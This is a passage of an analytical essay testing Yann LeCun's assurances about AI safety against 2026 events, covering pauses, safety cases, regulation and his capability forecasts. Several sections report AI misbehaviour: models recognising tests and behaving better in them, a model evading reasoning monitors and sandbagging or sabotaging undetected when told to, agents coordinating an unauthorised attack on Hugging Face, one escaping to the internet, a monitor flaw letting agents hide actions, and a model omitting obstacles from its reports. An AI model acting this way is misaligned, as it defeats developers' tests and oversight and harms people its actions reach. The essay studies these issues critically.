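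Repairs have held in other areas. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as much harder to jailbreak than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company reruns old jailbreaks against each new model to check that earlier repairs still work, at least for attacks it knows about. It also reports that Astra is less likely to delete data or make unauthorised transactions in simulated workplaces.

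### Models that recognise a test

A wing bends by the same amount under a given load whether an engineer or a storm applies it. Other products can behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. Researchers helped expose this by measuring the exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an LLM may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

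In a 2025 study, researchers including Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. They asked models to judge how likely each was to come from a test. Given one test and one real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would score 50%.

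Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research examined whether a model that recognises tests behaves differently in them. They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But o3's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less common. They therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from o3 recognising the tests.

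Test results could badly mislead a developer if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. The developer will measure a misbehaviour rate of 1%. If further training only teaches the model to recognise 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.1%. The developer appears to have fixed 90% of the problem, but the model still misbehaves in 10% of real tasks.

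Nobody has shown that the effect is this large. Developers can also make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI did this with Astra, simulating more than 54,000 of its staff's programming tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring after release helps for the same reason that measuring exhaust on the road did, though developers discover a problem this way only once customers are exposed to it.

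### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. Reading it has been one of the best ways to catch misbehaviour, because plans often appear in it openly. The outside investigators of the July attack used it somewhat as crash investigators use a cockpit voice recorder, and learned from it most of what they know about the agents' motives.

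When OpenAI released Astra, it disclosed that this source of evidence had become less reliable. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the technical documentation, which calls the change a "substantial decrease".

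OpenAI also measures how well a model can shape its own reasoning when told to, which it calls the controllability of the chain of thought. A higher figure is worse for anyone who relies on reading the reasoning, because the control belongs to the model, not to its operators. Forkast reports 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary text. The evasion happened when OpenAI asked for it, and the company's other tests suggest that Astra breaks rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a model can break rules less often and also become better at avoiding detection.

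But worse monitoring makes the improvement harder to interpret. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each misbehave 100 times, and the monitors catch 90 of Sol's cases but only 45 of Astra's. The number of flags halves although the behaviour is the same. The monitors also examine actions, which a model can't leave out as easily as a sentence in its reasoning, so worse monitoring probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Measuring how much it explains would require a check that doesn't depend on the chain of thought, and OpenAI concludes that it must develop such checks.

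The trend may continue. Astra uses looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers of the network several times before producing a token, so more of the computation can happen without leaving any text. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead the way towards an industry standard.

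OpenAI later proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross an agreed capability threshold. For the first threshold, it wants the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor the model, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. In aviation, the tools for studying failures improved along with the aircraft. If OpenAI is right about the trend, AI developers may be losing one of their best tools for studying failures as their systems become more dangerous.

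### Safety cases and the power to ground a system

In other dangerous industries, a company often has to present a safety case before it can operate. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie each case to the context in which a company deploys the system. A good case for a chatbot does little to show that the same model is safe with access to a company's database.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes different arguments for different systems. A developer can argue that a weaker model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. For a more dangerous one, the developer has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model won't use its abilities to cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to carry out catastrophic cyberattacks, because it rates the model at the highest level of danger in its own framework. It has to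 rely on tests and monitoring, so its case is weaker if the model recognises tests or conceals its reasoning.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This goes further than LeCun's procedure, in which regulation begins once a product is ready for wide release. The July attack is a reason to start with training, because most of the agents in it ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

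Several of the proposals resemble aviation practice. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, much as a flight recorder does. They should also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which further work must stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the run. Training should pause automatically if staff don't respond to an urgent alert in time. That rule would not have stopped the run on 27 June, because staff responded but decided to continue.

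OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". It admits that developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. Its guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished model. By November it had introduced safety cases into its own work and said they were slowing its releases.

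The managers with the veto all work for the company that wants to train the model, whereas in aviation even an experimental aircraft needs official permission to fly. The US government showed in June 2026 that it can take an AI model out of service, when its order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. But it acted over a minor jailbreak, and a power to withdraw products would not have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) explains that OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory safety requirements based on capability. That would bring AI closer to the aviation model, but regulators would still have no way to withdraw an open-weight model once people had downloaded it.

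### If the first serious failure is also the last

Yudkowsky's objection is stronger than the version LeCun gave TIME. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everybody if it goes wrong. He thinks that even if developers test their systems, methods that work on weaker ones may fail at that point, and nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

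The Comet shows how a test can mislead careful people. One of De Havilland's test cabins survived about 18,000 simulated flights, far more than the crashed aircraft had made, because engineers had earlier put it under unusually high pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal. Investigators discovered this only after the crashes. Developers may likewise fail to notice a difference between an AI system in a sandbox and one with a real chance to escape.

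LeCun replies that capability will grow gradually and that intelligence alone doesn't let a machine take over, so smaller failures will give people time to react. The record partly supports him, since AI systems have produced plenty of small failures and OpenAI changed its practices after July. But failures may not grow as smoothly as capabilities. In July, a single message asking for ideas grew into a coordinated attack within days.

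Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a capable system can cause a catastrophe only if it gains enough power, and that people can prevent this without solving alignment. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they recommend spreading defences across society so that safety doesn't depend on a single chokepoint. Better protection for hospitals and power stations would also help against criminals, whether or not Yudkowsky is right.

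Barak argues in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* that the damage a hostile system can do depends on how powerful it is compared with everybody else. He suggests that North Korea, with its present weapons, might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is a poor and isolated state. He thinks humanity could likewise survive a hostile superintelligence if well-behaved ones controlled much more computing power.

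This reply works only if the defenders are reliable, but many of them may be copies of the same few models and so share the same faults. Few of the active agents in July refused to join the attack, so running more copies added few dissenters. Defenders from several developers would be safer, as long as their faults were different. Barak doesn't treat the aircraft comparison as reassuring. He points out that AI developers don't have 50 years, and that they can't track a single outcome such as whether an aircraft landed safely.

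Yudkowsky's objection shows that decades of successful repair in aviation are weak evidence about AI, because the worst AI accident could end the process of repair. It doesn't show that a fatal first failure is likely, but LeCun still needs some reason to think that a recoverable failure will come first and that people will understand it in time.

### The climber and the chalk

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne argue that even if small failures come first, fixing them may make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, 4 feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be better to refuse, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, turning a broken bone into a fatal accident.

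Their argument about AI has the same structure. They define a serious safety failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, and assume that one will happen. They also assume that safety measures delay the first such failure until AI is more powerful, and that the more powerful AI is when it happens, the worse we should expect things to be. If we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse, then we shouldn't provide the safety measures. They offer this as a puzzle and invite readers to decide which premise to give up.

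The philosophers say their argument doesn't apply to aircraft maintenance because checklists don't obviously make aircraft more dangerous over time. Checklists may have helped airlines to use larger aircraft, which kill more people when they crash, but the benefits of air travel clearly outweigh this. The philosophers would worry more if engineers were working towards an aircraft that carried millions of people. LeCun's comparison therefore leaves out their concern that each success in AI safety encourages companies to build something more powerful.

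The obvious objection is that a serious failure isn't certain. Suppose an early failure would do 1 unit of damage, and a fix prevents it but leaves some chance of a later failure that does 100 units. The fix reduces the expected damage only if that chance is less than 1%. If AI becomes 10 times more dangerous again, the limit falls to 0.1%, so safety has to improve faster than danger grows.

Cappelen and colleagues doubt that AI can be made safe step by step, as aircraft were, because every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people. They also think near-perfect safety takes very fine control, whereas powerful systems can do damage almost at random. If AI itself helps with safety, they expect the balance between protection and danger to fluctuate, and a single moment when danger outweighs protection could be enough to cause a disaster.

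The calculation has a gap because it assumes that an early failure prevents the later one. The philosophers consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If nothing can save the town or the city, we should still save the village, even though the first attack will then be larger. They accept this, but reply that AI catastrophes aren't certain in the same way, and that a small disaster might frighten people into preventing a large one.

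The argument depends on whether small disasters make people stop, and recent evidence suggests they may not. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July incident and most of it for 11 days after the September one, then resumed with better safeguards. If companies will continue whatever happens, withholding safeguards only adds an earlier disaster. However, none of these incidents killed anyone, and a disaster that killed 10,000 people might produce a much stronger reaction.

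Cappelen and colleagues also allow an exception for some safety measures. Handles fixed along the rock would help the climber climb and let her catch herself when she slipped, so giving her those could be a good idea. A control that stops a model within 35 seconds is closer to a handle than to chalk, as are the protections that Narayanan and Kapoor want for hospitals and power stations. Training a model to misbehave less often in tests is closer to chalk, particularly if it also makes the model look safe enough to be given more access.

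## Whether developers would refuse to build a system they cannot control

If developers always stopped when they reached a system they could not control, it would matter much less which safeguards encourage them to build more powerful ones. LeCun expects them to stop. "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it," he said in Paris in June 2023, as Taylor reported. He also said the idea that a superintelligent machine would escape human control was "not the way anything works in the world", Mogg reported in *AI ‘godfather’ says fears of existential threat are overblown*. In an argument on social media the same year, LeCun wrote that, at worst, researchers would find no good way to make such systems safe and so would not deploy them.

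LeCun makes a prediction, whereas Pinker's warning against building an all-powerful, tamper-proof computer is good advice but not a prediction that everybody will take it.

### Building, testing and deploying

One of LeCun's remarks is about whether to build a system, and the other is about whether to deploy it. Not building a system rules out losing control of it, but a system that is built and not deployed still runs on company computers, where staff test it and may use it for their own work.

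The remark about building is hard to apply literally, because developers mostly find out what an LLM can do by training and testing it. Earlier models give some warning, and a company can stop partway through training, but developers usually have to build much of a system before they can tell that it isn't safe. In practice the claim is closer to LeCun's remark about deployment, in which developers build a system, test it and keep it off the market if it fails.

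OpenAI has deactivated the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported. But the attack happened during a test, and a decision not to deploy a model prevents only the harm that would have come after deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) said the company was strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training.

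A company can also use a model internally without selling it, and the riskiest internal use may be building the next model. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Anthropic has adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research that makes future models more capable.

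### What the claim assumes about developers

LeCun is right only if developers learn of a danger before it does harm, and every developer able to build the system then concludes that holding back is better than going ahead.

The record on early warning is mixed. OpenAI missed two months of signs before the July attack. But it stopped training another unreleased model when it found a new hazard and waited for new safeguards, according to an August TIME report cited in 董's *OpenAI押注Astra* (2026). In October, METR and Redwood Research described weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two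 organisations have not verified this.

Knowing about a danger doesn't always make people stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2023 that the bad case for AI was "lights-out for all of us", as Taylor recalled. OpenAI has built much more powerful systems since. LeCun considers it stupid to build a dangerous superintelligence without safeguards, but it may still be rational for a developer to do so.

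In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley explains why a developer might keep building advanced AI despite the risk of disaster. Suppose a developer thinks things have an 80% chance of going well if it builds the AI quickly, and a 60% chance if a rival does. If the rival will go ahead anyway, stopping lowers the chance of a good outcome by 20 percentage points. The developer therefore continues, even though it sees a one in five chance of disaster.

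Suppose also that the chance would be 95% if everybody slowed down together. Every developer would then prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but none could bring one about alone. Each might also believe that it is careful and its rivals are reckless. They can't all be right, but they will all go ahead as long as they believe it.

### Ten developers

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous system, and each has a 90% chance of refraining. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten refrain is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. To raise that to 90%, each developer would need about a 99% chance of refraining. But developers face the decision again with each new model. Over ten rounds, even at 99%, the chance that none of them ever goes ahead would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

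Real developers don't decide independently. They read the same research and hear about the same accidents, so a frightening result at one company may persuade the others to stop. If ten developers, each with a 90% chance of refraining, always made the same choice, the chance that they all refrain would be 90% instead of 35%. But they would also make the same mistakes. If they all relied on a test that a dangerous model could pass, all ten would go ahead, whereas ten independent developers would almost certainly include some who held back. Their restraint wouldn't help if a single system could cause a catastrophe, but it would limit the damage if the damage grew with the number of systems.

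Competition gives developers a reason to build a system even if they cannot control it. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", because whoever continues while others pause could take the lead. Suppose nine developers each refrain with a probability of 0.9, but the tenth, seeing how much it could gain if the others all stopped, refrains with a probability of only 0.5. The chance that all ten refrain then falls to about 19%. One defection can also lead to several more, because the remaining developers have less reason to wait.

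*Coordinated Pausing* proposes a way for developers to coordinate their decisions about when to pause. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its work. The other developers are told, and they pause related work too. They resume only after putting precautions in place and meeting safety thresholds. The first of the paper's four versions of the scheme is completely voluntary and relies on public pressure, so one developer could still carry on.

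### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

Several companies held back in 2026, though no law required it. After the July attack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. It stopped training its most capable models again after one of them reached the internet on 20 September.

According to The Straits Times, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause and announced this on 23 October. Before resuming, it fixed the flaws that its break-out tests had exposed. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That is a fairly modest standard, since routes that take more effort could remain.

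Anthropic paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks over the summer, after two incidents in which its models acted, or may have acted, without authorisation. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause.

As of December 2026, Anthropic is again delaying its work. It has postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company would use the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without Anthropic's safeguards. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

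Meta has also delayed a model. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay in September while implying that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. Like LeCun's argument, his assumes that each company will hold back when it should.

The best example in LeCun's favor is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld after internal tests. Nearly two months later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

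These decisions are good evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. OpenAI says its September pause came at "a real competitive cost". But nearly all of these decisions only delayed work for weeks or months while a company repaired something, and the company itself decided when the repair was good enough. LeCun can reply that these cases needed only a short delay, but his claim is about a system that nobody knows how to make safe. No company has yet had to give up a valuable line of work because it could find no repair.

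### What went ahead

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the company's Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September.

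OpenAI reserved Astra's strongest cyber functions for a small group and accepted that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that a ChatGPT user may have to review an action the safeguards flag, but when a business reaches the model through its own software, the task stops.

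The release doesn't directly refute LeCun, because "Critical" is a rating of what a model can do, not of whether anyone can control it. OpenAI's rules call for stronger safeguards at that level, and OpenAI judged that it had them. But the assurance that developers would refuse to build an uncontrollable system could fail through such a judgment. A company that has spent a great deal on a model and has customers waiting is much more likely to wrongly decide that its safeguards are adequate than to release a system it knows it can't control.

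*Astra* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which Altman gave his reasons for releasing the Astra model. He admitted to being excited and anxious. He argued that the world needs to see how such models perform in real use, and that it will need "aligned AI to manage the future phases of this transition". So he thinks withholding a model has its own dangers. That may be true, but a developer who believes it will sometimes build and release a system that a more cautious developer would refuse to build.

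OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how that model reported its work, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra despite a reporting problem. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's documentation, which rates the model Critical for cybersecurity. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that it rates High for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help develop better AI. It did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. The two models' reporting faults may differ a good deal in severity, but OpenAI evidently doesn't treat every decline in honest reporting as a reason not to release.

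The new model also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Both changes make it harder for OpenAI to realise that a model isn't safe, and LeCun's rule depends on developers realising this.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. A new version dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. In a close race no developer has a significant lead, so a pledge with this condition would not require anyone to pause when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

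Anthropic's behaviour since then has been better than the new policy might suggest, although it also fits the policy. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held its Mythos model back from February to June, and had probably given up much of a lead of several months. The company was apparently willing to give up a lead when it had one, but it might not stop while a rival was catching up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would find this out.

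### Whether anyone can check

One company's restraint encourages restraint at another only if the second company believes it is real. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the six-week delay, because outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing products, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway.

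Tech Trenches does believe that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic's prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Securities law thus gives outsiders some of the verification they otherwise lack, at least for companies that sell shares to the public. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause.

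Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, but investors clearly didn't panic. This reaction makes the delay weaker evidence that Anthropic will make painful sacrifices, but it also suggests that modest delays may cost companies less than they fear.

Outside evaluators could check more. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models have covertly worked against their developers. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, though OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge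 to give evaluators the same access as employees. The evaluators also can't stop OpenAI from training or releasing a model, though they can make it harder for the company to say it didn't know about problems they found.

### Why the companies asked for rules

AI developers have said for much of 2026 that they shouldn't be left to refuse alone to build systems they cannot control. In June, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. The same week, OpenAI argued that democratic governments must set the rules, "not private companies acting alone", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace development.

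OpenAI came closest to LeCun's claim in its 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. It says the company "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to promise the same. But it also says that OpenAI increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. The company has started to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so that others can compare progress. OpenAI considers perplexity the closest thing to an IQ score for models.

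Critics of the July letter replied that the industry was asking Washington to stop work the industry could stop itself. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) says this criticism has merit, as does the suspicion that large companies want rules that suit them. The suspicion is reasonable, but asking for a rule isn't necessarily hypocritical. A fishing boat owner may sincerely want a limit on everyone's catch and still keep fishing until there is one, because other boats would take whatever fish the owner left.

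The requests are a problem for LeCun's argument whatever the motive. If the companies are sincere, the people best placed to judge don't expect voluntary refusal to hold. If the companies are insincere, they are using safety for commercial advantage, which is a reason not to trust them with the decision.

### What liability and regulation could add

LeCun's defenders can appeal to companies' self-interest without assuming good intentions. A company whose agent wrecks a hospital's computers may face lawsuits, lose customers and attract new laws. These risks give companies a strong reason to avoid moderate harm, and probably explain some of their caution in 2026.

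The threat of financial loss is a weaker deterrent for the largest harms. If a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion. But a company worth $1.25 trillion, the valuation at which OpenAI was raising money in November, can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $12.5 billion, an eighth of the total. Lawsuits also come after the damage, and in the worst case nobody would be left to sue.

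Amodei wants both regulation and liability, "not either alone". He would have Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Tech Trenches reports that he also wants every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A legal waiting period would address the problem of the tenth developer, because a company that waited would no longer give its rivals the lead.

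The United States has only part of this. A federal order of June 2026 set up a programme for developers to give the government up to 30 days to review their most powerful models before release, but it is voluntary, as Internet Governance Project (2026) noted. Laws in California and New York apply to developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to Lawfare. This threshold spares small companies that are unlikely to build the most powerful models, but it would also miss a small company that did. American laws don't bind developers in China, who Amodei thinks are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

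Regulation could still make LeCun's prediction much more likely to come true. But at the 2023 event in Paris he opposed rules that would stall AI development and said keeping research "under lock and key" would be a mistake.

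## Missed capability forecasts and what they imply for the assurances

LeCun's opposition to slowing AI down rests partly on a forecast. According to Alliancy, he argued at Sciences Po in September 2026 that only an AI more intelligent than people could cause the dangers Amodei describes, and that LLMs are far from that level. If he is right, rules that hold LLMs back would be costly and prevent very little, so his record of predicting what LLMs can do matters.

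I count a forecast as failed if something it ruled out happened, or if its deadline passed without the predicted event. It has held if its deadline passed and it came true. Many of LeCun's forecasts have no deadline. A claim that LLMs will *never* do something can be disproved but not confirmed, so at best it has held so far. I count all other forecasts as undecided.

### Reasoning, mathematics and tools

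In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun said that the most intelligent AI systems had less common sense than a house cat. He is also widely reported to have said in that interview that no text explains that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, so no LLM trained on text would ever learn this, however large. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, so I would grade this forecast as failed. He could object that today's models also learn from images, but text-based models were already handling many such questions before training on images became common.

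LeCun's Harvard slides of March 2024 are easier to check. He wrote there that LLMs are good for writing first drafts, polishing prose and helping to write code, but not for reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as search engines and calculators.

This was a fair description of the chatbots of that month. LeCun had recently co-written a paper that tested GPT-4 on questions that are simple for people but hard for AI. GPT-4 had plugins that let it use outside tools, but according to Gizmodo, the paper still concluded that AI was well behind people in the ways that matter most. However, the slides also said that nobody could fix LLMs without a major redesign, so the list was a forecast as well as a description.

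It has failed on mathematics. The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI* covers a late-2025 debate in which Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, pointed out that LLMs could solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Models have since solved much harder problems. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched the top tier of its FrontierMath problems in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

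In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that predicting the next word works very well for coding and mathematics because they involve predictable sequences, while most of the real world is much less predictable (The Korea Times). This explanation is sensible, but he gave it after the results were known, and in 2024 he had grouped mathematics with the things that next-word prediction handles poorly.

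The forecast about tools has failed too, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face demonstrated at some length.

LeCun's best defence is that the redesign happened. One of his objections in the slides was that an LLM performs a constant number of computational steps between input and output, however hard the question. That is roughly true when the output is a single token. But a reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before it answers, and each one takes another pass through the network, so a hard problem can get far more computation than an easy one. Developers trained models to use this extra computation well, largely through reinforcement learning.

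That is a real change from the chatbots of 2024, but he recommended a different one. In his slides, he advised researchers to abandon generative models, which include LLMs, and to abandon reinforcement learning except to adjust the world model or the critic when a plan turns out badly. The companies that solved the mathematics problems kept using both generative models and reinforcement learning.

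Yann LeCun's claim about planning is harder to grade. In March 2024, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that an LLM could plan a journey in words if it had seen similar plans, but that it would be repeating a template and couldn't plan for a situation it had never encountered. He also conceded that people learn most of their high-level plans from others. In July 2026, agents facing impossible tasks divided up work, appointed coordinators and attacked a company they had no instructions to touch. OpenAI had trained some models to work in teams, so they had some relevant training. Still, after July it is very hard to maintain that LLMs can't plan in an unfamiliar situation. The incident doesn't affect his claim about planning muscle movements, which nobody expects a plan written in words to control.

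### How long a task AI agents can complete

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI progress on longer tasks. METR times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs an AI model on the same tasks. Models usually succeed more often on tasks that take people less time. METR fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people take, and the 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The model itself may need only a few minutes for a task of that length.

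METR estimated the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, a 61-fold increase in under two and a half years. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. In its January 2026 table, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, but it then corrected its method, which cut some recent values by up to 20%. Later estimates from several organisations are close to four months.

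METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. So nobody knows how long a task the newest models can complete, and cheating has spoiled at least one attempt to find out. METR's tasks also have clear goals and a program can usually score them, whereas an office job involves unclear requests and colleagues who change their minds. The measure also requires only a 50% success rate, which is a low standard and would be unacceptable for work such as payroll.

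Even so, a horizon of many hours is strong evidence against the view in the 2024 slides that LLMs help people write code but can't reason or plan.

### What is wrong with the error formula

LeCun's formula was meant to explain why LLMs would fail at long tasks. It gives the chance that an answer of *n* tokens is correct as (1 − *e*)ⁿ, where *e* is the risk of error at each token. With *e* = 0.001, the chance is 37% at 1,000 tokens but about 0.0045% at 10,000.

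Agents commonly write far more than 10,000 tokens on a task that would take a person a day, and they finish many such tasks. Under the formula, a model that succeeds half the time must have an *e* of about one in 14,000 at 10,000 tokens, and about one in 1.4 million at a million tokens.

Agents' transcripts still contain plenty of mistakes, many of which the agents go on to correct, so greater accuracy alone doesn't explain why the forecast missed. LeCun's formula treats a single wrong step as fatal because it leaves out the possibility of correction.

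Correction changes the result greatly. If a model notices and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, the rate of unrepaired errors is *e* × (1 − *r*). With *e* still at 0.001 and 99% of errors repaired, that rate falls to 0.00001, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is correct about 90% of the time.

Outside checks help in a similar way. If an agent solves a problem in only 10% of attempts, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution about 88% of the time, and a program that can recognise a correct solution can then pick it out. This may partly explain why progress has been fastest in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the work.

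The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun called "a very strong assumption" in the March 2024 interview, as quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. The assumption can be wrong in either direction. An early chatbot that wrote an illegal move into a chess game would often carry on as though the move were legal, and its next moves made even less sense. For a model like that, the formula underestimates the chance of further errors after the first mistake. If a model stops to recheck its last step, a mistake can instead make a correction more likely.

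LeCun was partly right, though. Success does fall as tasks get longer, which is why METR can measure a horizon. Suppose failures arrive at a constant rate per hour of human working time. A model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of 32-hour tasks, and it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. The real curve may have a different shape, but this helps to explain how a model can do a day's expert work and also fail at a small task. An exponential decline may be a decent approximation, but LeCun was wrong to apply it to tokens and to treat the failure rate as a fixed property of LLMs, because developers have been lowering it for years.

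### What he got right, and what is still open

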